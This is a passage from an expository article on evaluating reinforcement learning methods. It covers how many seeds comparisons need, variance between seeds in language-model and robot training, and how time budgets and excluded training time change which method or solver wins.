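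Highly cited papers often use one, three or five runs. Raising that to 100 would take at least 20 to 50 times as much computation, which Jordan, White and colleagues consider impractical when a single run takes hours. Finding the best algorithm with game-based weights could take 1,000 runs or more, unless one algorithm wins on every task. Adding tasks reduced the uncertainty, and comparing fewer algorithms often did too, except when the leader had a close rival.

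### Why ten runs were enough for Atari

These results seem to contradict Agarwal and colleagues' finding that about ten runs per game give intervals with close to 95% coverage, but the two experiments differ in almost every respect.

| | Agarwal and colleagues | *Position* |
|---|---|---|
| Summary | Median or IQM | Mean |
| Reference | Fixed random and human scores | Measured averages of all eight algorithms |
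| What counts as a miss | The interval for one algorithm misses | Any of eight intervals misses |
| Confidence level of each interval | 95% | 99.96% |
| Tasks | 26 Atari games | 14 small tasks |
| Runs that define the truth | 200 per game | About 334,000 per task |

The 99.96% confidence level comes from a Bonferroni correction. Jordan, White and colleagues divided the 5% error rate by 112, the number of algorithms times the number of tasks. For normally distributed estimates, the resulting interval is 1.8 times as wide as a 95% interval, and narrowing it to the same width takes 3.2 times as many runs.

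Judging by overlap adds to the cost. Take the two algorithms that differ by 0.05 again. If a researcher had chosen that pair in advance and computed a 95% interval for the difference, the interval would typically exclude zero after about 140 runs instead of 900. Correcting for all 28 possible pairs raises this to about 360. (These figures assume normal, independent estimates.)

The correction does not explain why the intervals missed so often. If they had worked as designed, at least one of eight intervals this strict would have missed in about 0.4% of studies, but with few runs the real rate was above 5%. Dividing the error rate by eight instead of 112 made misses more frequent. One cause may be that the bootstrap is least accurate at such extreme levels. With 10,000 redraws, each end of a 99.96% interval is the second or third most extreme redraw.

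Rare bad runs are another likely cause. They move a mean but hardly affect an IQM or a median. If a failure happens once in a thousand runs, a pool of 200 runs has an 82% chance of containing none, in which case neither the "truth" nor the samples on Atari would include it. A pool of 334,000 would contain hundreds of such failures. The measured references may also matter, because dividing by an average close to the lowest possible score turns a small error into a large one.

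The game-based weights cannot explain the misses, which also occurred with equal weights. The number of tasks could explain them, since errors cancel better over 26 games than over 14 tasks, but neither experiment separates this effect from the other differences.

A study that changed one feature at a time on the same data could show what lowers coverage. It could start with ten runs per task from the 37 million, fixed references, and an ordinary 95% interval around the IQM. If coverage is close to 95%, the small tasks are not the problem, and the researcher can switch to the mean, then to measured references, then to the strict correction, to see when coverage falls. If coverage is poor at the start, the Atari result does not carry over to other benchmarks.

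The same study is possible on the 59 control tasks for which Tanaka and Mahmood ran PPO and SAC 100 times each. A pool of 100 runs is large enough to test studies of ten runs, because its error is only about a third as large as theirs, but it is too small to test studies of 100 runs.

The disagreement matters less for rankings than for intervals. Agarwal and colleagues themselves found that 100 runs were needed to establish a 10% gain using the median, and they doubt that faster computers will solve the problem. Ten runs may give a valid interval around a robust summary statistic, but that interval will often be too wide to rank two similar algorithms.

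### Testing how an algorithm works

Jordan, White and colleagues recommend more scientific testing, their term for controlled experiments on how an algorithm behaves. Their example is about exploration, which means getting an agent to try unfamiliar actions instead of settling for the first reward it finds.

They used a maze of four rooms with two goals. One goal is ten steps from the start and pays 5, and the other is 17 steps away and pays 10. One move in three goes in a random wrong direction. On top of Sarsa(λ), an older learning algorithm, they tested two ways to encourage exploration, separately and together:

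- **A bonus for novelty:** the agent gets an extra reward of $\beta/\sqrt{\eta(s,a)}$, where $\eta(s,a)$ is the number of times it has taken action $a$ in state $s$. With $\beta = 1.5$, the bonus is 1.5 the first time and 0.15 the hundredth time.
- **Restarts in rarely visited places:** each episode begins in a state that the agent has already reached, with a probability inversely proportional to the number of visits.

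One experiment varied $\beta$ from 0 to 5 and measured how evenly the agent spread its visits. A larger bonus made the visits more even, especially early in training. With a small bonus, the agent got stuck at the nearby goal. At $\beta = 5$, it practically ignored the real rewards until the bonus had worn off. In another experiment, agents with restarts spent more time in the far room, regardless of the bonus or how random the moves were.

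The last experiment tested whether exploration improves the policy everywhere or only along the usual route. The maze is small enough to compute the best achievable value of every state, so the researchers could measure how far each agent was from it. Exploration improved the policy over a larger part of the maze, and restarts had the widest effect. They worked about as well as starting in a uniformly random state, which suggests that much of their benefit comes from where episodes begin. None of the agents came close to the best values, possibly because the learning steps did not shrink over time.

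A benchmark's ranking of the two methods would have depended on the chosen $\beta$, but the results would not have shown this. These experiments used 100 runs per setting, which was practical because the maze is tiny. It is still unknown whether the findings hold for neural networks, which have to estimate how familiar a state is.

When an algorithm needs so much compute that researchers can run it only once, Jordan, White and colleagues suggest asking questions about that single run. For example, a researcher could pause training, briefly switch the exploration method, measure the effect, and then restore the original state.

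*The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2025) recommends a similar shift, from building agents that set records to finding insights that hold across settings. It also defends Atari as a benchmark that researchers understand well, and advises them to look at individual games instead of overall averages. However, estimates for a single game are less precise because they cannot be pooled with results from other games.

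Scientific testing suits researchers who want to know whether their idea works for the reason they think. It is less useful to someone who is choosing between a learned policy and a solver's controller for a particular job and needs to know which scores higher.

### Faster simulators

Another response is to make runs faster. *Accelerating Goal-Conditioned RL Algorithms and Research* (2024) cites the computing time given in *Position* as a reason for building a benchmark that simulates on graphics processors. Running thousands of copies of a task in parallel on the same chip that trains the network removes the main bottleneck.

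The *CRAX* simulator reaches between 340,000 and a million steps per second, which is 25 to 180 times the peak of Safety-Gymnasium, an older benchmark of the same kind. A full evaluation took two weeks on one GPU and would have taken close to a year with the older benchmark. On one task, a PPO run of 500 million steps takes 13 minutes, so 100 runs take 22 hours.

This speed made the developers' 20-seed test practical. The half-width of the 95% confidence interval averaged about 90% of the mean with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five.

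Whether the gains from running more than five seeds are small depends on the size of the difference a researcher wants to detect. A t-interval of ±22% with five runs cannot separate two methods that are 10% apart. If the spread stays the same, the interval narrows to about ±13% with ten runs and ±8% with twenty. On the hardest tasks, it was still about ±30% with 20 seeds because some runs failed to learn anything useful.

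More seeds also don't correct for poor tuning. On one *CRAX* task, changing one setting that limits the size of PPO's updates raised the rewards of three methods from between 25 and 34 to about 81. That put them ahead of FOCOPS, which had been beating them. A hundred seeds with the old setting would have produced a precise but misleading ranking, so some of the time that a fast simulator saves should go into tuning.

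Training runs are short only where someone has written a fast simulator. *CRAX* cannot simulate some kinds of collision because its physics engine does not yet support them. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* describes a simulator that takes under 10 minutes to train a policy for steering a tiny magnetic robot through blood vessels, so ten runs per setting were easy. In earlier work, one policy took 45 hours of training on real hardware, and another method took up to 10 days to converge.

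### Language models

Reinforcement learning is also now a standard way to train language models. The model writes answers, a program or another model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A faster simulator helps little here, because most of the computation goes into running and updating the model.

*The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) compared design choices on a model with 8 billion parameters. Its shorter experiments used 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours each, and its longer ones used 16,000. At 3,500 GPU-hours per run, running each of two methods 100 times would take 700,000 GPU-hours, or about 80 years on one GPU.

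Smaller projects need much less compute. *AgriManager* (2026), which trains language models to make farming decisions, used 1,054 GPU-hours for 90 runs, or about 12 GPU-hours per run. Comparing two methods with 100 runs each would take about 2,300 GPU-hours, less than a third of the 7,721 the whole project used. The project instead ran three seeds in each of 30 settings.

The number of runs needed depends on the spread between seeds, and several recent papers have measured it. In most of them it was about one percentage point or less:

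- *Visual Evidence Prototype-Guided Policy Optimization for Visual Reasoning* (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model three times with a standard method. The average accuracies were 84.64%, 84.18% and 84.79%, a standard deviation of 0.32 points.
- *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) found standard deviations of 0.7 to 1.0 points for a 7-billion-parameter model that writes code, and below 0.5 for one with 32 billion.
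- *SD-Search* (2026) found 0.8 points over five runs of a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine.
- *MLToolBench* (2026) found 1.0 point over three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model.

Other measured standard deviations are larger. *Coding Agent Memory Post-training* (2026) trained two methods five times each, at 120 to 140 GPU-hours per run, and got standard deviations of 2.9 and 3.5 points. Verma measured about 5.

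These differences greatly affect the cost. To detect a gain of two points with 80% power, the formula from the second view gives 4 runs per method if the standard deviation is 1 point (5 or 6 after correcting for the small sample), about 40 if it is 3.2, and 99 if it is 5. So neither three seeds nor Verma's hundred is a general rule for language models.

The small standard deviations may be too low. If scores are normally distributed, a standard deviation of 1.0 point from three runs has a 95% confidence interval of about 0.5 to 6.3 points. Changing the seed also often varies only part of the process. In *MLToolBench*, every run started from the same model, which had already learned from worked examples, so the 1.0-point standard deviation excludes any variation from that earlier stage.

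Results can vary a lot in the stage before reinforcement learning, when a model learns from examples. In *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language*, three runs of a 35-billion-parameter model at this stage differed by up to 7.7 points. Its developers had been comparing training recipes one run at a time, and found that changing the recipe affected the score less than changing the seed did.

*PRIOR* (2026) repeated reinforcement learning three times from each of two starting models. The final scores had a standard deviation of 0.19 points for one model and 1.08 for the other. With three runs each, the standard deviations would differ at least this much about 6% of the time even if the true spreads were equal, so this is not strong evidence that the starting model affects stability.

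Pairing the seeds can reduce the number of runs needed, though not reliably. *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026) trained two methods with the same three seeds, and on the smaller model the gains were 2.1, 2.4 and 2.1 points. The two methods' scores had standard deviations of 0.46 and 0.60, so the gains varied less than a quarter as much as they would have with independent runs. In the visual reasoning paper, the three paired gains were 3.24, 3.70 and 2.50, which is slightly more variation than independent runs would have given. The 95% interval for the mean gain runs from 1.64 to 4.65 points, so the new method is very likely better, but the top of the interval is almost three times the bottom.

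Some of the noise takes little compute to remove, because it comes from testing rather than training. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) collected 60,000 task attempts by language-model agents and found that the score of one unchanged system varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points between test runs, even when the model always chose its most likely next word. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) tested nine models 20 times each and found the largest swings on small test sets. One of these, the AIME 2024 mathematics contest, has 30 questions, so one more correct answer adds more than 3 points.

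*OpenThoughts-Agent* (2026) measured the noise from both training and testing. Three nearly identical training runs, each taking 46 hours on 24 GPUs, had average scores within 1.6 points of each other on one group of benchmarks and within 2.0 on another. Testing one of these models twice gave results that differed by 0.3 to 3.7 points on most individual benchmarks, and by about 11 on a benchmark with 50 tasks. For a single benchmark, adding test questions may therefore improve reliability more than another 1,100 GPU-hours of training. The claimed gain of about 5 points from reinforcement learning is well outside the spread between training runs, although two of the three runs differed from the main one in small training choices as well as in chance.

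Establishing a large gain is still affordable because a few runs can be enough. *MLToolBench* reports that the new method beat the baseline by 20.8 points on tasks like those in training, and that each of its three runs beat all three baseline runs. Defending a two-point gain on a model that takes thousands of GPU-hours to train would require either an unusually stable method or a more modest claim.

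### Robots

Large differences are just as easy to see in robot control. *PPO vs. SAC* (2026) trained each algorithm five times to control a space robot with two arms. SAC succeeded in 69% to 85% of test episodes, depending on the seed, and PPO in 1% to 14%. With a gap this large, ranking the two on this task doesn't require 100 runs.

Small differences are especially hard to detect on physical robots, because people have to supervise the tests, which limits how many they can run. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) trained a low-cost arm to copy recorded demonstrations, which is not reinforcement learning but has the same testing problem. With 100 demonstrations, a model trained from one seed succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts. A model from another seed succeeded in 0 of 10, and again in 0 of 10 when the researchers repeated the test, often because it did not start moving. With two seeds per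 setting, the researchers could not tell whether a dip in their results came from the amount of data or from the seeds.

*Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* (2025) tested policies from three seeds per method on a real humanoid robot that carried extra weight, had altered feet and walked on a soft mat. All three policies from one common training method collapsed. Another method gave inconsistent results across seeds, while the paper's own method walked steadily with every seed. Three seeds were enough to reveal an unreliable method here, but too few to show that the steady one rarely fails.

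Some robotics researchers choose among policies trained from different seeds. In *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026), policies from different seeds learned different ways to put a peg into a hole. Some dropped the peg above the hole and caught it, which worked in simulation but needed timing the real gripper could not manage. The researchers therefore trained several policies, tested each in simulation with random errors added to its actions, and used the one that performed best. They found that this test predicted performance on the real robot well.

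Simulated runs take little enough compute that training several policies and picking one is a sensible way to get a working robot. However, the training and selection then become part of the method being compared, so a rival method that trains a single policy is at a disadvantage unless it gets the same number of attempts and the same selection test.

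## How the time budget changes which method wins

A fair comparison of two methods needs a limit on how long each attempt may last and a unit to measure it in, as well as an equal number of attempts. A method that learns a lot from every step can still take more wall-clock time, and the best solver under a five-minute limit may not be the best under a one-hour limit.

### Steps, updates, hours and tuning

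An environment step is one action and its result. A gradient update is one small correction to a network's weights. Processor time adds up the work of all the cores in a computer, so eight cores working for an hour use eight hours of processor time. Wall-clock time is the time that passes from the start of a run to its end. Tuning time is the time people and machines spend choosing settings before the reported runs.

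| Budget | Question it answers | Where it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Environment steps | How much experience does the method need? | Physical robots, slow simulators |
| Gradient updates | How many corrections does the network need? | Versions of one algorithm |
| Processor time | How much computing does the method use? | Solvers, rented computers |
| Wall-clock time | How long until there is a usable policy? | Training in fast simulators |
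| Tuning time | How much work comes before the first good run? | New tasks without known settings |

Papers that propose a new learning algorithm usually measure the training budget in steps. A step count does not depend on the machine, and it is the right measure when each step wears out a robot. Hamed, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints*, argue for measuring it in hours when people train a policy in simulation and then use it elsewhere. Users can easily generate more simulated steps, but they cannot add days before a deadline.

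Gradient updates are the weakest basis for comparing different algorithms, because one update may use 256 stored steps and another 2,048 fresh ones. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends also stating the number of steps, the batch size, how often the agent updates per step and whether it reuses old data. The book also includes the time a finished policy needs for each decision, which none of the five budgets covers. A network that takes 100 milliseconds is fast enough to reroute internet traffic every five seconds, but too slow to schedule transmissions within a millisecond.

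Researchers who build solvers often measure processor time, as Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown (2025) did when testing SAT solvers in *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration*. A solver gains nothing by this measure when it spreads its work over eight cores, so the measure suits a user who pays for computing but not one who is waiting for the answer. It also provides no obvious way to compare time on an ordinary processor with time on a GPU.

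### PPO's 2,048 copies of a task

Hamed and colleagues trained PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2 six times each on 18 tasks from the DeepMind Control Suite, and plotted the same runs against steps and against hours.

PPO is an on-policy algorithm, which means it learns from what its current policy has just done and then discards that experience. SAC and TD-MPC2 are off-policy algorithms that store their experience in a replay buffer and learn from it repeatedly.

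SAC and TD-MPC2 generally reached strong performance in the fewest steps, most clearly on three tasks, including finger-spin, in which a simulated finger has to keep an object turning. PPO often reached it in the fewest hours, and finger-spin was again one of the clearest cases, so the order on that task reversed when time was measured in hours instead of steps.

PPO trained on 2,048 copies of the task at once, while SAC and TD-MPC2 each used one. Each of PPO's copies therefore needs only about 19,500 steps to reach the 40 million total that the plots cover. Hamed and colleagues describe this as a comparison of the algorithms in their usual configurations, and propose testing parallel versions of SAC and TD-MPC2 next.

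The plots against hours are approximate. The researchers multiplied the number of steps by the average time per step over a representative stretch of training, which leaves out anything that happens only at the start, such as compiling the program. These plots also highlight the best of the six runs, while the plots against steps show the mean. Highlighting the best run favours the method whose results vary more, which was PPO in Tanaka and Mahmood's experiments. The plots may therefore overstate PPO's lead a little, though they show all six runs faintly in the background, and a gap in speed that comes from 2,048 copies is unlikely to depend on which run is highlighted.

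Hamed and colleagues also tested another possible reason for PPO's popularity in robotics. Engineers usually vary the simulated masses, friction and motor strength during training so that the policy copes with a real robot, and this might hurt other algorithms more than PPO. The researchers trained all three algorithms with four ranges of variation and tested them on altered versions of each task, 15 from each of two groups. The variation often helped and sometimes hurt, but it did not consistently favour any algorithm, so training time remains the better explanation.

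### Simulation time and learning time

A simple model explains much of this reversal. Suppose a method needs $N$ steps to reach a given score. Each step takes the simulator a time $c$ and costs the method a further time $a$ for learning. The total time is

$$T = N\,(c + a).$$

Suppose that method X, a hypothetical example, reuses its data, so it needs only 1 million steps but spends 5 milliseconds learning from each. Method Y, also hypothetical, needs 20 million steps and spends 0.02 milliseconds on each.

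| Simulator speed | X | Y |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 steps per second | 84 minutes | 10 minutes |
| 1,000 steps per second | 100 minutes | 5 hours 40 minutes |

X needs a twentieth as many steps as Y in both rows. The two methods take equally long when the simulator runs at about 4,100 steps per second, and Y is the better choice on a faster simulator.

The number of steps $N$ depends mainly on the method and its settings. The learning time $a$ depends on how often the method updates its network, and on the code and the processor. The simulation time $c$ depends on the method only because some methods can use thousands of parallel copies of the simulation and others cannot.

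Evidence from other simulators fits the model. In *Plug-and-Play Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms for Large-Scale Flow Control* (2026), agents learn to control fluid flows that take a lot of computing to simulate. PPO and SAC needed similar training times, except on one group of tasks with very many parallel transitions, and TD-MPC, the predecessor of TD-MPC2, was the fastest of the standard algorithms. Learning time hardly matters when simulation takes up most of the computing time. The slowest method took 1.5 to 2 times as long as the others because it also has to backpropagate through the simulation.

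Changing only the simulator can also change training time. *Accelerating Safe Reinforcement Learning with Massive Parallelism* (2026) trained a simulated four-legged robot with one algorithm on two versions of the same physics engine, MJX and MuJoCo Warp. Training with 8,000 copies of the task was much faster than the standard setting on both versions, but one version was faster than the other. On another task, the faster 8,000-copy setting gave similar rewards to the standard one and kept within the safety limits better.

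The hardware also favours some methods. *MuJoCo Playground* (2025) notes that GPUs are especially good at processing the large batches that on-policy algorithms use. Some robot tasks that once took days on several computers now take minutes or hours on one GPU.

The choice of simulator may have put SAC and TD-MPC2 at a disadvantage in the experiment by Hamed and colleagues. The tasks run in MJX, which MuJoCo's developers built to simulate thousands of scenes at once. SAC and TD-MPC2 each trained on a single scene, for which MJX can be ten times slower than ordinary MuJoCo on a CPU, according to the MJX documentation.

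How much this matters depends on the share of time spent on simulation. If the simulator took three quarters of SAC's time, one ten times faster would cut the total by about two thirds. If it took one quarter, the total would fall by only 23%. Timing the simulator and the learning code separately for a few minutes would show which case applies, without the need to repeat a training run.

### FlashSAC: an off-policy method built for speed

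In *FlashSAC*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) redesigned SAC, an off-policy method, for parallel simulation, which would not help much if off-policy methods were slow by nature. FlashSAC trains on 1,024 copies of a task and stores up to 10 million steps. It makes 2 gradient updates for every 1,024 new steps, whereas the single-copy version makes one update per step. To learn enough from so few updates, it uses a network of 2.5 million parameters, 5 to 12 times the usual size, and batches of 2,048 stored steps. Large networks tend to make off-policy learning unstable, because the agent learns from its own predictions and errors can build up. FlashSAC therefore keeps the network's weights, internal signals and corrections within fixed bounds.

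A comparison of FlashSAC with a well-optimised PPO covered 25 tasks in four GPU simulators. On the 15 simpler tasks, such as moving a gripper or walking on four legs, the two performed about equally, with FlashSAC slightly ahead. On the 10 tasks with many joints, such as turning a cube in a robotic hand or walking on two legs, FlashSAC reached better results in much less time.

The largest differences were for a humanoid robot that was trained in simulation and then walked in the real world. On flat ground, FlashSAC needed about 20 minutes of training and PPO about 3 hours. To climb stairs, FlashSAC needed about 4 hours and PPO nearly 20.

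In the simulator comparison, PPO trained for 200 million steps and FlashSAC for 50 million. PPO's run used about three times as much computing, so each PPO step used roughly three quarters as much as a FlashSAC step. With computing per step this similar, the outcome in the model above depends on $N$, which favours the method that reuses its data. PPO's wall-clock lead over ordinary SAC therefore came largely from how people ran SAC.

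Most of the redesign's gain came from changing the method to use fewer updates, larger networks and larger batches. Faster code alone, through less precise arithmetic in some calculations, saved 5% to 10% of the time. Even FlashSAC needs different settings when there is only one copy of the task, where Kim and colleagues raised the number of updates per step 512-fold and cut the batch to a quarter. A claim that FlashSAC is fast both with one copy and with many is therefore about two configurations.

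Tuning does not explain the result, because FlashSAC used one set of settings on all the GPU tasks, apart from the discount factor, while the rival methods had settings tuned for each task. A more serious concern is that Kim and colleagues used published results for the rivals where available. The step counts in a published learning curve are reliable, but the hours depend on the machine that produced it. The humanoid comparison avoids part of this problem because both methods used the same rewards and the same procedure for transferring the policy to the robot.

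*Bridging the Gap* (2026) brought SAC up to PPO's reward on legged robots but could not match its training time. It argues that the remaining difference in training time is hard to remove because SAC learns from more varied data, which requires more updates per step, and needs a learning rate about ten times smaller to stay stable. FlashSAC removes the need for the extra updates by using larger batches and networks. The two papers disagree less than they seem to, since one of the robots in *Bridging the Gap* is the four-legged ANYmal, and FlashSAC had only a small advantage on four-legged robots.

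A later paper, *FlashRFCL* (2026), used FlashSAC on tasks with one demonstration and a reward only on success. Over five seeds, FlashSAC was slightly faster in both steps and hours than FastTD3, another off-policy method built for speed. PPO failed completely, but it could use the demonstration only to choose starting positions, while the off-policy methods could also learn from it directly. A table of hours to success would have no entry for PPO, and a longer time limit would have helped only if PPO had eventually started learning.

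### One hour on small and large planning problems

Hudák and colleagues compared their method, Lexpop, with RFPG, the gradient method of Galesloot and colleagues, on seven hidden-model POMDPs. Both methods had one hour and ten seeds. Which method won depended on the size of the problem.

Lexpop first trains a network with PPO on a few of the possible models, using 256 simulations in parallel. It then extracts a controller, finds the model in which this controller does worst, adds that model to the training set and trains again. It repeats this until the hour is over. The table gives the interquartile mean of the ten exact worst-case values, using the better of the two extraction methods on most of the tasks. Higher values are better on every task.

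| Benchmark | States | Models | RFPG | Lexpop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rover | 86 | 6,000 | 299.2 | 294.7 |
| Obstacles(8,5) | 380 | 12,000 | −205.1 | −218.3 |
| Network | 4,000 | 140 | 3.51 | 3.78 |
| Avoid | 13,000 | 1,600 | −174.2 | −163.2 |
| Drone | 44,000 | 3,200 | 0.01 | 0.59 |
| Avoid, enlarged | 45,000 | 7,056 | −228.4 | −170.5 |
| Moving obstacles | 262,000 | 400 | −2,113.8 | −86.9 |

RFPG beats Lexpop on the two smallest problems and loses on the rest, by a wide margin on the large ones. The two methods are close on Avoid, where RFPG's best run was slightly better than Lexpop's.

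RFPG calculates how every state of the model affects the controller's value before it changes any probability, so each round takes longer as the model grows. Lexpop's simulations visit only some of the states, and a simulated step takes about as long in a large model as in a small one. This difference comes from the methods, so a faster computer would not remove it, but it would move the point at which Lexpop takes the lead, because RFPG could finish more rounds in the hour. The experiments ran on a laptop processor, the Ryzen 7 7840U, and a strong GPU might help Lexpop's parallel simulations more than RFPG.

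RFPG could not finish even its first round on Drone and Moving obstacles, so Hudák and colleagues cut its controllers from the usual maximum of four memory nodes to one, which means no memory. Lexpop's controllers had about ten nodes on Drone and five on Moving obstacles. The cut helped RFPG, which would otherwise have produced no controller, but it leaves two possible explanations for the score of 0.01. RFPG may have had too little time, or a controller without memory may be unable to do the task however long the solver runs. Lexpop can extract a controller of any chosen size, so a one-node version would show how much of the gap comes from memory. That would take a few extra extractions and no new training.

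The one-hour limit also excluded the time spent tuning Lexpop. For each benchmark, Hudák and colleagues chose the length of each training round, from 25 to 150 iterations, and the number of iterations before the first extraction. On several benchmarks they also set the reward for reaching the goal by hand, at 160 to 400 points. Longer rounds leave time for fewer extractions, so the best round length depends on the time limit, and settings that work well for an hour may be poor for ten minutes or ten hours.

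### Would another time limit change the SAT winner?

Solver competitions publish enough data to test how the time limit affects the ranking. Graham and colleagues took the running times of the 42 solvers in the 2023 SAT Competition and recalculated the ranking with other time limits and penalties. The official score was PAR-2 with a limit of 5,000 seconds.

The winner, SBVA-sbva_cadical, stays first for every penalty when the limit is 5,000 seconds. When the penalty is 2, it stays first for limits down to about 1,000 seconds. Around that limit, it is almost equal with the solvers that officially came third and fourth, and the third-placed solver leads over a narrow range. Below that, the fourth-placed solver is best.

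The rest of the ranking is less stable. Graham and colleagues added up how many places each solver moved between two rankings. Dividing their totals by 42 gives the average move:

| Change from the official rule | Average move per solver |
|---|---|
| Penalty 1 instead of 2 | 1.3 places |
| Only the number of solved problems counts | 0.8 places |
| Limit of 4,000 seconds | 0.7 places |
| Limit of 2,000 seconds | 2.2 places |
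| Limit of 1,000 seconds | 4.0 places |
| Limit of 100 seconds | 6.9 places |
| Limit of 10 seconds | 12.0 places |

In two random rankings of 42 solvers, a solver's position would differ by 14 places on average, so the results of a ten-second contest are weak evidence of which solver would win a long one.

The time limit matters more than the penalty for unsolved problems. On a plot of the share of problems still unsolved against time, a higher penalty only adds weight to the last point, while a lower limit cuts off the end of the curve, where slow but thorough solvers catch up on the hard problems.

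If one solver's curve is never above another's, that solver cannot score worse under any time limit or penalty. Graham and colleagues call this first-order stochastic dominance, and found that the winner dominated only the solvers in 8th and 16th place. It also led the solver in 21st place at every time beyond about 10 seconds, which would satisfy nearly every user, since fewer than 10% of all solutions took less time than that.

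The winner may therefore not be the best choice when the time limit is unknown. Graham and colleagues measured each solver's regret, or how much worse it does than the best solver for the limit that turns out to apply. The winner could have a large regret if the limit was short, but the fourth-placed solver never did.

Entrants designed their solvers for the 5,000-second limit, and a different rule might have produced different programs, as with Drifters in the path-counting contest. The competition also stopped every run at that point, so we can't tell from the data which solver would win with 10,000 seconds.

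### Training time that the clock leaves out

A solver usually starts from scratch on each problem, while a learned policy may take days to train and then answer in a second. If the comparison leaves out training time, the learned policy will look very fast.

Suppose training takes 10 hours and the policy then needs 1 second per problem, while a solver needs 5 minutes. The policy saves 299 seconds each time, so it takes $36{,}000/299$, or about 120 problems, to make up for its training. With 10 problems, its real cost is about an hour each. With 1,000 problems, it is 37 seconds each. In general, a policy with training time $T_{\text{train}}$ and running time $s$ beats a solver with running time $t$ after

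$$n = \frac{T_{\text{train}}}{t - s}$$

problems of similar value, provided that the policy still works on all of them.

In 2021, Google researchers described in *Nature* a network that decides where to place the large blocks, called macros, on a chip. They reported that it produces a layout in under six hours, which covers adapting an already trained network to a new design on up to 16 GPUs. The same researchers stated that the network had first trained for 48 hours on 20 earlier designs, using 20 GPUs. The reported time therefore includes at most 96 GPU-hours for each new design and leaves out 960 GPU-hours of earlier training. For a company designing one chip, the total compute is about eleven times what the reported time includes. Spread over ten designs, the earlier training adds 96 GPU-hours to each, which still doubles the compute.

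One rival method was simulated annealing, which makes random changes to a layout, keeps improvements and sometimes accepts a worse layout to avoid getting stuck. It needs no training, but its speed depends heavily on the code. *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement* (2023) built a stronger version, with two new ways of choosing the first layout and a new C++ program for scoring layouts. This version ran several copies in parallel and kept the layout with the best score. A learned method can look better simply because its developers wrote a slow baseline, so readers have to check the baseline's speed as well as whether training time was excluded.

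Solvers can have hidden training time too. Graham and colleagues' program, COUP, searches automatically for good settings of a SAT solver. They ran it for 96 hours on each combination of solver and problem collection, then tested the chosen settings with a limit of 60 seconds per problem. They gave another search program, SMAC, the same time, which is fair because both do the same job. A comparison between the tuned solver and its default settings would have to add the 96 hours to the tuned solver's time. If tuning saved 10 seconds per problem, it would take about 35,000 problems to recover those hours.

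In a second experiment, on seven single POMDPs, Hudák and colleagues count both training and extraction time. Lexpop took about 23 minutes to train and another 2 to 8 to extract a controller. They gave the solver SAYNT 30 minutes. Each network learned only one POMDP, so all of its training time counts towards that problem. Lexpop won on five of the seven models, including the largest, where it reached 0.58 and SAYNT 0.40. SAYNT won clearly on one of the smaller models, where the aim was to avoid penalties (−36.9 against −48.7), and was about level with Lexpop on the smallest (8.59 against 8.54).

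### Remedies and their costs

The most useful remedy is to plot each method's value against time. The curves show whether the ranking holds for every limit up to the longest one tested and, if not, where it changes. Hudák and colleagues plotted such curves for both of their experiments. On the large single POMDPs, SAYNT starts from a controller without memory and fails to improve it, while PPO keeps learning. Doubling the limit would probably not have let SAYNT catch up on those models. A shorter limit might also have left Lexpop ahead, because most of the networks were close to their final performance within the first quarter of training, about six minutes.

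For solvers that store their best controller, the curve takes almost no extra time to produce, since the program only has to record the time and value of each improvement. For a learned policy, every point needs either simulated episodes, which add noise, or an extracted controller. At 2 to 8 minutes per extraction, six points would add 12 to 48 minutes to each run. This measuring time should not count against the method, because a user would not need the measurements. Hamed and colleagues could draw their second set of plots without new training, but recording the actual time at each point would have been better than converting steps into hours, and just as easy.

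Reporting scores at several limits takes even less computation if the method runs the same way whatever the limit. One run of 5,000 seconds then contains the result for every shorter limit, which is how Graham and colleagues re-scored the competition without running any solvers. This does not work for a method whose run depends on the limit, for instance because it shrinks its learning steps on a schedule or sets the length of its training rounds to fit. Such a method needs separate runs and tuning for each limit.

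Users are most likely to ask how long a method takes to reach a target. Reporting this time makes differences easy to grasp, such as 20 minutes against 3 hours for the walking robot. But the choice of target can change which method wins, as the drone task of Andriushchenko and colleagues showed, so researchers should fix the target before seeing any results and preferably report times for two or three targets. A target should also be a number, such as an average return of 800, because somebody has to judge whether a real robot's walking is "stable".

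Stating the hardware requires no extra experiments. A useful description must include the processor, the number of cores, the GPU, the simulator and its version, and the number of parallel copies of the task. Readers can use it to recognise a comparison that favours one method, but not to work out what would happen on their own machine. That requires running the methods again, ideally on one computer with a GPU and one without, which at least doubles the computing bill and adds more if a method is very slow without a GPU.

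The remaining option is to repeat the comparison with a longer limit. The original hidden-model experiment ran RFPG and two versions of Lexpop on seven benchmarks, with ten seeds and one hour per run, which took about 210 hours, or nine days on one machine. Repeating all of it with a four-hour limit would take 35 days. Giving extra time only to the method that lost, and only where the result is in doubt, takes less machine time. Ten hours for each RFPG run on Drone and Moving obstacles would take 200 hours. If RFPG, with its memory restored, still could not finish a round, the one-hour limit would not explain its failure there. If it overtook Lexpop, the table would need a second column for the longer limit.
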